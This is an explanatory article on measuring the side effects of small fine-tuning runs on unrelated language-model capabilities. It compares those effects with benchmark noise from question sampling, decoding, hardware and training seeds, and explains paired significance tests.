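# Side effects of small fine-tuning runs on unrelated capabilities, and how they compare with benchmark noise

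## What a small fine-tuning run is and how its side effects are measured

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller set of examples. Companies and researchers use it to teach a model something its general training covered only a little, such as bar-exam law or the exact format of a call to a weather service. In narrow fine-tuning, all the examples come from one task, domain or style. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that the model uses for everything else, so the model's scores in arithmetic, general knowledge or programming may shift even though none of the examples involved those subjects. These side effects are hard to measure because benchmark scores also vary when nothing of interest has changed. The size of that variation is called the noise floor.

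The concern that new training can damage existing abilities is older than language models. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one, and then on the 17 that contain a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the network's accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting. Research on language models also uses "forgetting" for much smaller losses, and for cases where an ability may remain but be harder to elicit.

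### The run itself

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A fine-tuning run needs a starting model, which in most of this research already follows instructions, and a file of examples, typically prompts with responses. The training program takes a small batch of examples at a time, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error on that batch, and moves it slightly in that direction. The learning rate controls the size of these moves. One full pass through the file is called an epoch, and small runs often stop after one or two.

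Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained for two epochs on 2,674 chemistry questions. That takes about 334 weight updates with batches of 16 examples, or about 84 with batches of 64. Their learning rates for the smaller of their two main models ranged twentyfold, from 0.000005 to 0.0001, so runs described as "fine-tuned on the chemistry questions" can change the model by very different amounts. Runs also differ by chance, because the order of the examples, the initial values of any added weights and the answers that the model samples all depend on a random number generator. A number called the seed fixes the generator's output.

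Small fine-tuning runs vary considerably in size. Besides the chemistry set, Joshi and colleagues used 1,501 bar-exam questions and 4,046 examples of tool calls. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 to 13,000 examples per task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) collected 49 datasets from research on whether narrow training, for instance on bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave elsewhere. The smallest has 90 examples, the largest has about 33,000, and the most common size is 6,000. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) used mixtures of 60,000 and 126,000 examples that combined general material with legal or medical material, so its runs are larger and less narrow than most of the others.

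### Ways of training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given responses token by token. For a prompt x and a response made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the program minimises

loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token and the sum runs over the response. A token at probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a token at probability 0.1 adds 2.30. The pressure is therefore strongest where the response departs from what the model would have written anyway. The responses can come from people, from a stronger model or from the starting model itself. Responses sampled from the model as it currently stands are on-policy data. All others are off-policy, including the starting model's own answers once training has moved the weights.

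In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from responses it writes itself rather than from supplied examples. A reward function scores the responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Chen and colleagues used a checkable reward, where a program gives each response 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt (five in their case) and compares each response's reward with the group's average. It then raises the probability of responses that scored above the average and lowers the probability of those that scored below it.

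Thede and colleagues also studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other.

Each of these methods can update all the weights or only a small addition to them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices for each chosen weight matrix; the model adds their product to that matrix. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, which Domingues and colleagues chose, the two thin matrices together have 262,144, or 1.6% as many.

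### KL divergence

Studies of forgetting often ask how far a run has moved the model's output probabilities, and the usual measure is the KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log (P(i) / Q(i)).

The KL divergence between two distributions, P and Q, is zero when they are the same. Suppose a starting model answers a question "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each, and the fine-tuned model answers "yes" with probability 0.9. With the starting model as P and natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. With the fine-tuned model as P, it is 0.37. The gap widens as the fine-tuned model becomes more certain. At a probability of 0.99 for "yes", the two figures are 1.61 and 0.64. The order matters because the divergence is an average weighted by P, so it becomes very large when Q gives a very low probability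 to an answer that is common under P.

Chen and colleagues use this asymmetry to contrast the two main methods. The target is the distribution of responses that training aims for. SFT minimises the divergence with the target as P (the forward KL), while RL with a penalty for leaving the starting model minimises it with the model being trained as P (the reverse KL). For real models, each outcome is a whole response, and there are far too many to list, so researchers estimate the divergence from a sample. Chen and colleagues used 100 examples.

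### Gain and drop

The target task is the one that the fine-tuning data is meant to teach. Write A for accuracy in per cent. Chen and colleagues define

target-task gain = A(after, target) − A(before, target)

non-target drop = average over the other tasks of [A(before, task) − A(after, task)].

Both are in percentage points. If a model goes from 70 to 71 on one unrelated benchmark, from 60 to 58 on another and from 50 to 45 on a third, the separate drops are −1 (a gain), 2 and 5, and the non-target drop is 2. Joshi and colleagues instead subtract the score before fine-tuning from the score after, so a loss is negative in their formula.

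In the example, the two-point average hides a five-point loss. The average also gives every benchmark the same weight, regardless of length, and depends on which benchmarks the researchers picked. In Chen and colleagues' main comparison, two of the five non-target tasks in each average test safety behaviour (resistance to jailbreaks and the handling of harmful prompts). Part of a published drop may therefore have nothing to do with capability. Where a paper gives figures for individual tasks, they are more useful than the average.

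Thede and colleagues report changes relative to the starting score, so their figures can't be compared directly with changes in points. A fall from 50 to 45, for example, is five points but 10%. They also object to using accuracy as the only measure. They define forgetting as any systematic drift that harms a model's abilities, default behaviour or reliability in following instructions, and they track things like wordiness and consistency over several turns of conversation. Their objection is reasonable because users notice such changes, but accuracy is still the measure that most studies share.

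### The recurring benchmarks

Seven tests come up again and again.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual scoring | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 school, university and professional subjects | Fixed options | 14,042 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene | Fixed options | 10,042 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions on which common misconceptions suggest a false answer | Fixed options | 817 |
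| GSM8K | School arithmetic in word problems | Written answer, final number | 1,319 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Written answer, final result | 5,000 |
| IFEval | Obeying checkable instructions, such as a word limit | Written answer, checked by program | 541 |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions | Written code, run against tests | 164 |

When the answer options are fixed, the tester can compare the probabilities the model assigns to them and take the highest, so the model doesn't need to write anything. The last four benchmarks are generative, which means the model must write a complete answer that a program can read. A correct MATH solution earns nothing if the model doesn't put the result in the box that the grader reads, so a generative score reflects both the ability under test and how reliably the model presents answers in the required form.

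Papers that report scores on the same benchmark may test it differently. Joshi and colleagues' main experiments score MMLU on fixed options, whereas Chen and colleagues make it a generative test by asking the model to reason and then write "The answer is" with a letter. Researchers also test on subsets. *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance* (2026) uses all 1,319 GSM8K problems but a 500-problem version of MATH, while Domingues and colleagues use 200 items each from GSM8K and IFEval, so each answer is worth half a point. A comparison of scores before and after a run is sound only if the questions, prompt and grading rule stay the same, and drops reported in different papers are rarely the same quantity.

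### What "the same data" can mean

Much of the argument over forgetting is about whether the training method matters when the data is the same. Researchers use "the same data" to mean three different things.

Some comparisons use the same prompts with different responses. Chen and colleagues trained on one set of prompts per task, with responses from a larger model, the starting model, or the model during its own RL training. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) used the same prompts and answer-checking program for GRPO and for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples answers and trains on the correct ones. Domingues and colleagues kept the prompts the same to separate the effect of the responses from the effect of the subject matter. For twelve of the thirteen datasets in their main experiment, they trained a second model with the same prompts, settings and seed but with harmless responses.

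Training on the same data can also mean using the same prompts and responses with different training objectives. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning on identical demonstrations. SFT trains the model on the demonstrations word for word. In self-distillation, the model writes its own answer and is trained to match the probabilities from a slowly updated copy of itself, which has the demonstration added to its prompt.

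Finally, it can mean the same responses and objective under different training settings. For SFT on their smaller main model, Joshi and colleagues ran all 21 combinations of seven learning rates and three batch sizes on each dataset.

Whether the training method matters can depend on what a comparison holds fixed. If RL and SFT share only their prompts, the algorithm and the source of the responses both differ, so a gap between the two methods can't show which difference is responsible. If the responses are also the same, a gap points to the objective, provided that each method ran at settings that suit it. If the objective is the same too, only the learning rate, batch size and length of training can differ, and many people would not call those a method.

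### A checkpoint or a recipe

A fine-tuning run produces a checkpoint, the file of model weights at the end of training. The recipe consists of the starting model, dataset, method and settings that another laboratory would need to repeat the run, but it does not fix the random seed. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) made the same distinction for the training of BERT, an older language model, between the "artifact" that an experiment tests and the "procedure" that produced it. They released 25 versions of the model, trained in the same way but with different random starting weights and orders of examples, so that researchers could make claims about the procedure.

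Someone deciding whether to deploy a fine-tuned model mainly needs to know whether that particular checkpoint changed. One fine-tuning run is enough to answer this. The uncertainty comes from the finite number of test questions and, on generative benchmarks, from the sampling of answers, and more testing reduces both.

Finding out whether a fine-tuning recipe changes models in general requires repeated runs with different seeds, because adding test questions only measures the same checkpoint more precisely. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026), a study of models that operate websites, one seed scored 5.1 points above a baseline of 49.1%, but the average over six seeds was 49.7%. That checkpoint's improvement on those tasks was real, but the recipe raised the score by only 0.6 points on average.

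Many published experiments fall between the two. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on each of thirteen datasets, with one seed for each of the 104 resulting checkpoints. They calculated their error margins by resampling the test questions and state that these margins exclude variation between training runs. Averaging over thirteen datasets partly averages out that variation, as repeated seeds would, but for any one model and dataset, the effect of the data can't be separated from random variation between runs. Running several seeds on one starting model would separate them for that model, but a claim about models in general also needs several starting models.

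## How much benchmark scores vary when the training data stays the same

A benchmark score can change for several reasons unrelated to the training data. The test contains only some of the possible questions, the model may sample a different answer each time, different hardware rounds numbers differently, and training runs with different seeds end at different weights. Most of these effects come to less than a point on a multiple-choice test with 10,000 questions, but on a mathematics test with 30 questions, sampling different answers is often enough to move the score by about five points.

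### The choice of questions

A benchmark is a sample from all the questions its makers could have asked. Suppose a model would answer a proportion p of those questions correctly, and the test contains n of them, drawn independently. The standard deviation of the score over different draws is then

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is largest when a model answers half the questions correctly (p = 0.5). At that score it is √(0.25/30) = 0.091, or 9.1 points, with 30 questions, 3.5 points with 200, and 1.6 points with 1,000. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives ±17.9, ±6.9 and ±3.1 points. For a model that scores 90%, the standard errors are 5.5, 2.1 and 0.9 points. At either score, halving the standard error requires four times as many questions.

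At a score of 50%, the full benchmarks have standard errors of 3.9 points for HumanEval, 2.1 for IFEval, 1.4 for GSM8K and 0.4 for MMLU. On the 200-question subsets that Domingues and colleagues used, the standard error can reach 3.5 points. These errors apply to a single score. When the same questions are used before and after fine-tuning, part of the error cancels in the comparison, because both versions of the model are tested on the same hard questions. The next section covers paired tests, which use this.

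### Sampled answers

Language models usually choose each token at random according to the probabilities they compute, so the same model can score differently each time it is run on the same test. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured this variation for nine reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They ran each model 20 times on three mathematics tests, changing only the sampling seed. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems and AMC'23 has 40, so one question is worth 3.3 points on AIME'24 and 2.5 on AMC'23. The third test, MATH500, has 500 problems from MATH. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with scores varying most on the two short tests.

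The top of that range is hard to reconcile with sampling alone. If a model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ, and its answers to different questions are independent, then

variance of the score over repeated runs = (1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Each term in the sum is at most 0.25, so the standard deviation on 30 questions is at most 9.1 points. A figure of 15 is more likely the gap between a model's best and worst runs. The same paper's later results table, which covers ten runs of each model on the short tests, shows no standard deviation above 9.0.

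For a fixed set of questions, sampling noise is usually smaller than the standard error from the previous formula, because a model gets some questions right almost every time and others almost never, and those questions add little variance. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the starting model for many of the others, averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, whereas the formula gives a standard error of 8.3 points for that score. On MATH500 it averaged 84.9% with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, though that was measured over three runs.

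Averaging repeated runs of the test reduces this noise. The average of ten runs has a standard deviation √10 times smaller than a single run's, so 4.8 points becomes 1.5. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests as short as AIME'24.

They then re-tested a set of published models with the same software and hardware, after choosing the best sampling settings for each model. Many published gains from reinforcement learning (RL) disappeared. The OpenRS developers had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points over their starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. When re-tested, the three OpenRS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME'24, against 28.7% for the starting model. Of the RL models trained from that starting model, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the benchmarks, with 37.0% on AIME'24. Two others did better on AIME'24, but most of the gain did not carry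 over to AIME'25.

Sampling noise can account for a shift of a few points on a short test, but not for one of twenty points on a test with 500 questions. RL raised the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, from 51.7% to 73.5%. Supervised training on worked reasoning also produced large gains. OpenThinker, which was trained this way from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 30.5% on AIME'24 and 88.3% on MATH500, compared with 12.3% and 77.1% for the original model.

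Test settings also affect scores. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, moved average scores by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens, moved them by up to 8. One model's average AIME'24 score over three runs was 22.2% with one testing program and 17.7% with another. These differences are systematic, and they matter mainly when researchers compare their fine-tuned model's score with a pre-fine-tuning score copied from someone else's paper.

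### Hardware and numerical precision

Greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable token, avoids random sampling and should give the same score on every run. In practice, the score can still change with the hardware.

This variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order depending on the type of chip, the number of chips and how many requests they process together. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when two are almost tied. Every later token depends on that choice, so a long chain of reasoning can end at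 a different answer.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports greedy-decoding results for 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of up to 9 points across the combinations. In FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps more digits, the variation was close to zero. Models that don't write long chains of reasoning varied less.

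Greedy decoding is not always safer than sampling, because repeating a greedy test on the same machine may only reproduce the same error. When Hochlehnert and colleagues sampled answers from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the standard deviation on AIME'24 was 6.3 points, but they could reduce this noise by averaging repeated runs.

Users of a shared server may not control all the conditions that affect their results. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that users can see varying results even when the server's calculations are deterministic. One condition that can change is which other requests the server is handling at the same time. The variation can disappear on a machine the tester controls. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) generated greedy answers to 5,156 questions twice with the same setup and got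 identical text for every one.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also compared five computing clusters and found gaps of up to 8 points on AIME'24 for a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenRS model and 6 points for the larger DeepSeek model. Hardware probably explains only part of these gaps. By default, they averaged ten sampled runs on that test. With a standard deviation of 6 points per run, the highest and lowest of five such averages would typically differ by about 4.4 points by chance.

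### Pretraining seeds and neighbouring checkpoints

Few researchers have measured how much a new seed changes the results of pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, because repeating it is expensive. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models of 7 billion parameters on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They saved 21 checkpoints per run, calculated the standard deviation of benchmark scores between seeds at each checkpoint, and averaged the 21 values.

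A cheaper measure needs only one training run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked at how much a score fluctuates between the last n checkpoints. If mᵢ is the score of checkpoint i and m̄ is the average, then

noise = √(Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² / (n − 1)) / m̄.

Dividing by m̄ expresses the result as a fraction of the score rather than in points. Their measure of signal is the largest score difference between any two models trained with similar computing power, divided by the models' average score. A benchmark with a high signal-to-noise ratio separates models well.

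To check that checkpoint noise is a fair substitute for seed noise, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models of about a billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise correlated strongly with the noise from both sources, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. They then measured checkpoint noise in larger models from the OLMo 2 family, using the last 30 checkpoints, spaced 1,000 training steps apart.

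The second, third and fourth columns of the table come from Madaan and colleagues, and the last two come from Heineman and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Average score, 7B models (%) | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | 95% margin from choice of questions (± points) | Checkpoint noise, 1.5B model (% of score) | Checkpoint noise, 32B model (% of score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
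| MMLU | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 4.1 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 15.3 | 2.4 |
| MATH | 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 25.0 | 4.0 |
| HumanEval | 11.9 | 1.11 | 3.98 | 12.4 | 3.7 |

The small seed figures come from models that were weak even by 2024 standards. Their MMLU score is about what guessing would produce, and they solved almost none of the mathematics problems, where a score of 1.5% leaves little room for variation. Madaan and colleagues found that the spread stayed fairly constant as scores rose during training, which is some reason to expect similar values in better models, but we can't tell from their runs how much scores vary around 80% on GSM8K.

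Madaan and colleagues describe seed variation as generally well below the 95% margin. They compare one standard deviation with 1.96 standard errors, which makes the seeds look less important than they are. On MMLU, the standard deviation across seeds (0.57 points) is larger than one standard error from the choice of questions (0.37), and on GSM8K the two are about equal. On HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, the choice of questions causes more variation than the seed.

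The checkpoint figures for the 32-billion-parameter model are more relevant to current systems. For a model that scores 80% on both GSM8K and HellaSwag, noise of 2.4% on GSM8K amounts to 1.9 points, while the noise on HellaSwag would be 0.2 points. The three generative benchmarks are noisier than the two with fixed options, and by a much wider margin in the small model. These fluctuations occur during ordinary pretraining, with no new dataset. A fine-tuning run that shifts a GSM8K score by two points may have had no more effect than another thousand steps of pretraining would, although fine-tuning uses different learning rates, so the comparison is only rough.

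Adding more questions to a benchmark doesn't always make its scores less noisy. Heineman and colleagues used a language model to generate a test of more than 30,000 questions, and found that scores on it fluctuated more between checkpoints than scores on 300 questions from ARC Easy, a school science test. Changing how a test is scored can help more. They measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answer text instead of counting correct answers. For models of about a billion parameters, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 6.1 to 25.1 on HumanEval.

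### Fine-tuning seeds

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, measured how much the random seed matters in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, 2,100 times on four sentence-classification tasks from the GLUE benchmark. The standard deviation of accuracy was 6.9 points on RTE, which has 2,500 training examples and tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. It was 0.28 points on SST, which has 67,000 examples and tests whether a model can tell if a film review is positive. The initial weights and the data order contributed about equally to the variation.

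On the smaller tasks, some runs failed and scored about as well as always guessing the most common label. RTE scores formed two clusters, one for runs that had learned the task and one for runs that had not. A standard deviation describes such results poorly because few runs score near the average.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a model from 2019, with five different seeds. They call their measure of spread a variance, but their formula is for a standard deviation. The standard deviation ranged from 0.07 points on a question-matching task to 18.2 points on the version of RTE in SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. The average score on that RTE task was only 69.6%, so some of the five runs probably failed there as well.

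Zhou and colleagues also compared individual answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.24 points across runs, but two runs gave the same answer to only 94.8% of the questions.

The failure rates from BERT and RoBERTa may not carry over to LoRA runs on current models. Both studies used old models and trained a new, randomly initialised output layer, whereas a LoRA run normally starts with one matrix in each added pair set to zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the starting model. Both studies also measured accuracy on the task being trained, not on unrelated tasks.

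### Three seeds in a Greek reasoning study

Kirouane and Petrocheilos provide a more recent measurement. They wanted models that reason in Greek as well as answer in it. Their main dataset has 59,107 Greek examples with worked reasoning, including mathematics (38%), science (19%) and logic (9%). Their seed experiment used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 4 billion of its 36 billion parameters for each token.

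They trained it with LoRA at rank 32 and a learning rate of 0.0002, for one pass through the data in batches of 32. That is about 1,850 weight updates, several times as many as in the chemistry runs of Joshi and colleagues, so this spread may be larger than a very small run would produce.

They spent weeks interpreting differences between versions of their dataset and built five more versions before they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. They tested each model with greedy decoding on 1,000 Greek questions in mathematics, commonsense and logic.

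| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Greek share of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 100% |

The scores span 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. That range is wider than any difference the researchers had seen between datasets or training recipes when comparing single runs. In one such comparison, training on the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning gave a score of 69.5, compared with 69.0 for the same number of examples chosen at random and 69.5 for the whole collection. The only accuracy difference they still defend comes from comparing 15 separately trained models.

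Logic accounted for 6.9 of the 7.5 points lost from the average score in the second run, because the logic score fell by 20.6 points and the average gives equal weight to the three subjects. The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown, and the logic score averages the success rates for those three classes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe one model in which a change of seed cut the success rate on true statements from 84.7% to 17.3% but did not change the rates for the other two classes. The model had begun to answer "unknown" where it used to answer "true". A shift of that size lowers the logic score by 22 points and the average by about 7. They regard it as a change in the model's preferred answer rather than a loss of reasoning ability, which is plausible because only one class was affected.

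Formatting also varied. The prompt asked for the answer on a separate final line, and the share of responses that omitted this line ranged from 3% to 41%. The language of the reasoning did not change, but that measure was already at its maximum and had little room to vary. The typical length of the reasoning, which had no such limit, stayed between 132 and 152 words.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos compare the result with a sampling error of ±3.4 points for 1,000 questions and conclude that variation between training runs is roughly twice as large. They don't show how they calculated ±3.4. The simple formula for sampling error gives a 95% margin of ±2.6 points for a score of 76%, though a logic score averaged over classes of unequal size would have a somewhat larger error. The seed was the larger source of uncertainty with either figure.

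Three runs give only a very uncertain estimate of how much bigger the spread is. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 27.7, and even that interval assumes that scores are normally distributed. Two scores near 76 and one near 69 could be ordinary scatter, or they could mean that this recipe usually works and occasionally fails, as BERT did on RTE. The model's mixture-of-experts design may also contribute, because small differences early in training can send tokens to different groups of parameters. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did not test a conventional model for comparison.

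A later part of the same study suggests that gentler training produces less noise. As a control for an RL experiment, the researchers trained one of their fine-tuned models on 2,000 prompts with random rewards, at a learning rate of 0.000001. Accuracy on 5,156 questions went from 73.7% to 74.0%, and the share of responses without the requested final line went from 24.1% to 22.1%. This was a single run, but it comes close to directly measuring the effect of a small amount of training when there is nothing useful to learn.

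### What the Greek study found on forgetting

All 12 fine-tuned models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos first checked showed a loss in commonsense, with a deficit of 3.0 points. When they asked the same 300 questions again and requested only the letter of the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. The agreement among the 12 models was therefore weaker evidence of forgetting than it looked, because repeating the training protects against an unlucky seed but not against a flaw in the test that affects every fine-tuned model in the same way.

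They also tested general ability in the four models they released, which they had trained on a later mixture of matched Greek and English examples. They used nine Greek and five English benchmarks with fixed answer options. Compared with its starting model, the Qwen model changed by 0.1 points in each language. The two Nvidia models gained 3.8 and 1.7 points in Greek and lost 2.0 and 1.1 in English. The model based on OpenAI's Gpt-OSS-20B lost 3.2 points in Greek and gained 1.0 in English. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that training caused almost no forgetting.

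English MMLU fell in all four models, by 1.3 points for Qwen, 5.0 for Gpt-OSS, and 9.4 and 6.1 for the two Nvidia models. English HellaSwag rose in all four, by 1.0 to 11.4 points, which offset much of the MMLU loss in the averages. MMLU is a large test, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain falls of five to nine points. However, each model was trained with only one seed, and nobody knows how much MMLU would vary between repeated runs of this recipe.

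Their explanation for the Gpt-OSS result is also incomplete. An earlier version had lost 7.3 points in Greek and 7.7 in English. Adding a 2% share of examples that trained the model to write the requested answer line recovered all of the English loss and more than half of the Greek loss. They infer that the problem was mainly format. But these tests compare the probabilities of fixed options and don't require a written answer, so a missing final line could not have lowered the score directly. The recovery still shows that a small change to the data can reverse a loss of this size.

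### Seeds and a behaviour that training did not target

To judge a side effect, one would ideally know how much the seed changes scores on tasks unrelated to the training data. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring this in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, although they tested safety rather than capability. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of 14,624 harmless instructions, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. After every epoch, they measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled.

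After four epochs on one of the datasets, Llama fulfilled between 73% and 82% of requests, depending on the seed. This was the widest range among 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch, so it overstates the typical spread. Fine-tuning raised the share of fulfilled requests well above the starting model's in every combination, so the seed affected only the size of the increase.

Fraser and colleagues also tested individual models five times each with random sampling. The results generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the starting models. If capability tests follow the same pattern, researchers who re-test only the starting model will underestimate the noise floor.

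### The sources compared

When sources of variation are independent, their variances add, so the largest source accounts for most of the total. A standard error of 1.6 points from 1,000 questions and a seed effect of 4.4 points combine to √(1.6² + 4.4²) = 4.7 points, and adding questions could not bring the total below 4.4. Most of the figures below come from small or old models. The Greek study used a large, recent model, but only three seeds.

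| Source of variation | Benchmark type | Size | Models and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Any, with a score near 50% | Standard error of 9.1 points (30 questions), 3.5 (200) or 1.6 (1,000) | Formula |
| Sampled answers | Written mathematics, 30 questions | Standard deviation of about 2 to 9 points for models scoring above 10% | 1.5B and 7B models, ten runs each; Hochlehnert and colleagues |
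| Sampled answers | Written mathematics, 500 questions | Standard deviation mostly below 2 points | 1.5B and 7B models, three runs each; Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Hardware and precision, greedy decoding | Written mathematics, 30 questions | Standard deviation up to 9 points in BF16, near 0 in FP32 | 7B reasoning model; *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* |
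| Pretraining seed | Fixed options (HellaSwag, MMLU) | Standard deviation of 0.2 and 0.6 points | Ten 7B models, MMLU at chance level; Madaan and colleagues |
| Pretraining seed | Written answers (GSM8K, HumanEval) | Standard deviation of 0.4 and 1.1 points | The same ten models, with very low scores; Madaan and colleagues |
| Neighbouring checkpoints | Fixed options (HellaSwag, MMLU) | 0.3% and 1.2% of the score | One 32B model; Heineman and colleagues |
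| Neighbouring checkpoints | Written answers (GSM8K, HumanEval, MATH) | 2.4% to 4.0% of the score | One 32B model; Heineman and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence classification, on the trained task | Standard deviation of 0.3 points (SST) and 6.9 (RTE) | BERT, hundreds of runs per task; Dodge and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning seed | Language understanding, on the trained task | Standard deviation of 0.07 to 18.2 points | RoBERTa-large, five seeds; Zhou and colleagues |
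| Fine-tuning seed | Written Greek mathematics, commonsense and logic | Standard deviation of 4.4 points (95% interval 2.3 to 27.7) | 36B mixture-of-experts model, three seeds; Kirouane and Petrocheilos |
| Fine-tuning seed | Safety, 440 unsafe requests | 9 points between lowest and highest, in the most extreme case | 1B model, five seeds; Fraser and colleagues |

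## How to test whether a change in score exceeds the noise

Most benchmark comparisons before and after fine-tuning use the same questions both times, so a test based on the questions whose results changed is more sensitive than one based on the two average scores. This test can show that one checkpoint changed, but a claim about the training recipe also has to account for variation between training runs.

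### Why overlapping error bars mislead

In an invented example, a model answers 750 of 1,000 questions correctly before fine-tuning and 720 afterwards, so its accuracy falls from 75% to 72%. The 95% confidence intervals are 72.3% to 77.7% before and 69.2% to 74.8% after. Many readers would attribute the drop to noise because these intervals overlap.

Requiring that the two 95% confidence intervals not overlap is too strict a test, even when the models answer different questions. In that case, the standard error of the difference is √(1.37² + 1.42²) = 2.0 points, so a drop of 3.9 points would be significant at the 5% level, but the intervals only separate at 5.5 points. Dividing the observed drop of 3 points by its standard error gives z = 3/2.0 = 1.5. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time.

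The bigger problem with comparing the two intervals is that both models answered the same questions. Each interval allows for the chance that the 1,000 questions were unusually easy or hard, but an easy set would have raised both scores and left the difference about the same. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) makes this point about its own overlapping intervals, which it says "answer the wrong question".

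### The paired comparison

Suppose the individual answers in the example look like this.

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 670 | 80 |
| **Wrong before** | 50 | 200 |

Only the 130 questions whose result changed carry information about the direction of the change. If fine-tuning had no overall effect, each of them would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The difference between heads and tails in m tosses has a standard deviation of √m, so

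z = (losses − gains) / √(losses + gains) = (80 − 50) / √130 = 2.6.

Chance alone would produce a z this far from zero about 1% of the time. The standard error of the drop is now √130 / 1,000, or 1.1 points, and the 95% interval for the drop runs from 0.8 to 5.2 points. This checkpoint did get worse at questions of this kind. Statisticians call this calculation a sign test or, for right and wrong answers, McNemar's test.

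The two accuracies alone are not enough to determine whether the change exceeds the noise. With 230 losses and 200 gains, the scores would still be 75% and 72%, but z would be only 1.4.

Later work on the statistics of language-model tests mostly builds on Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which gives the general formula for two models A and B:

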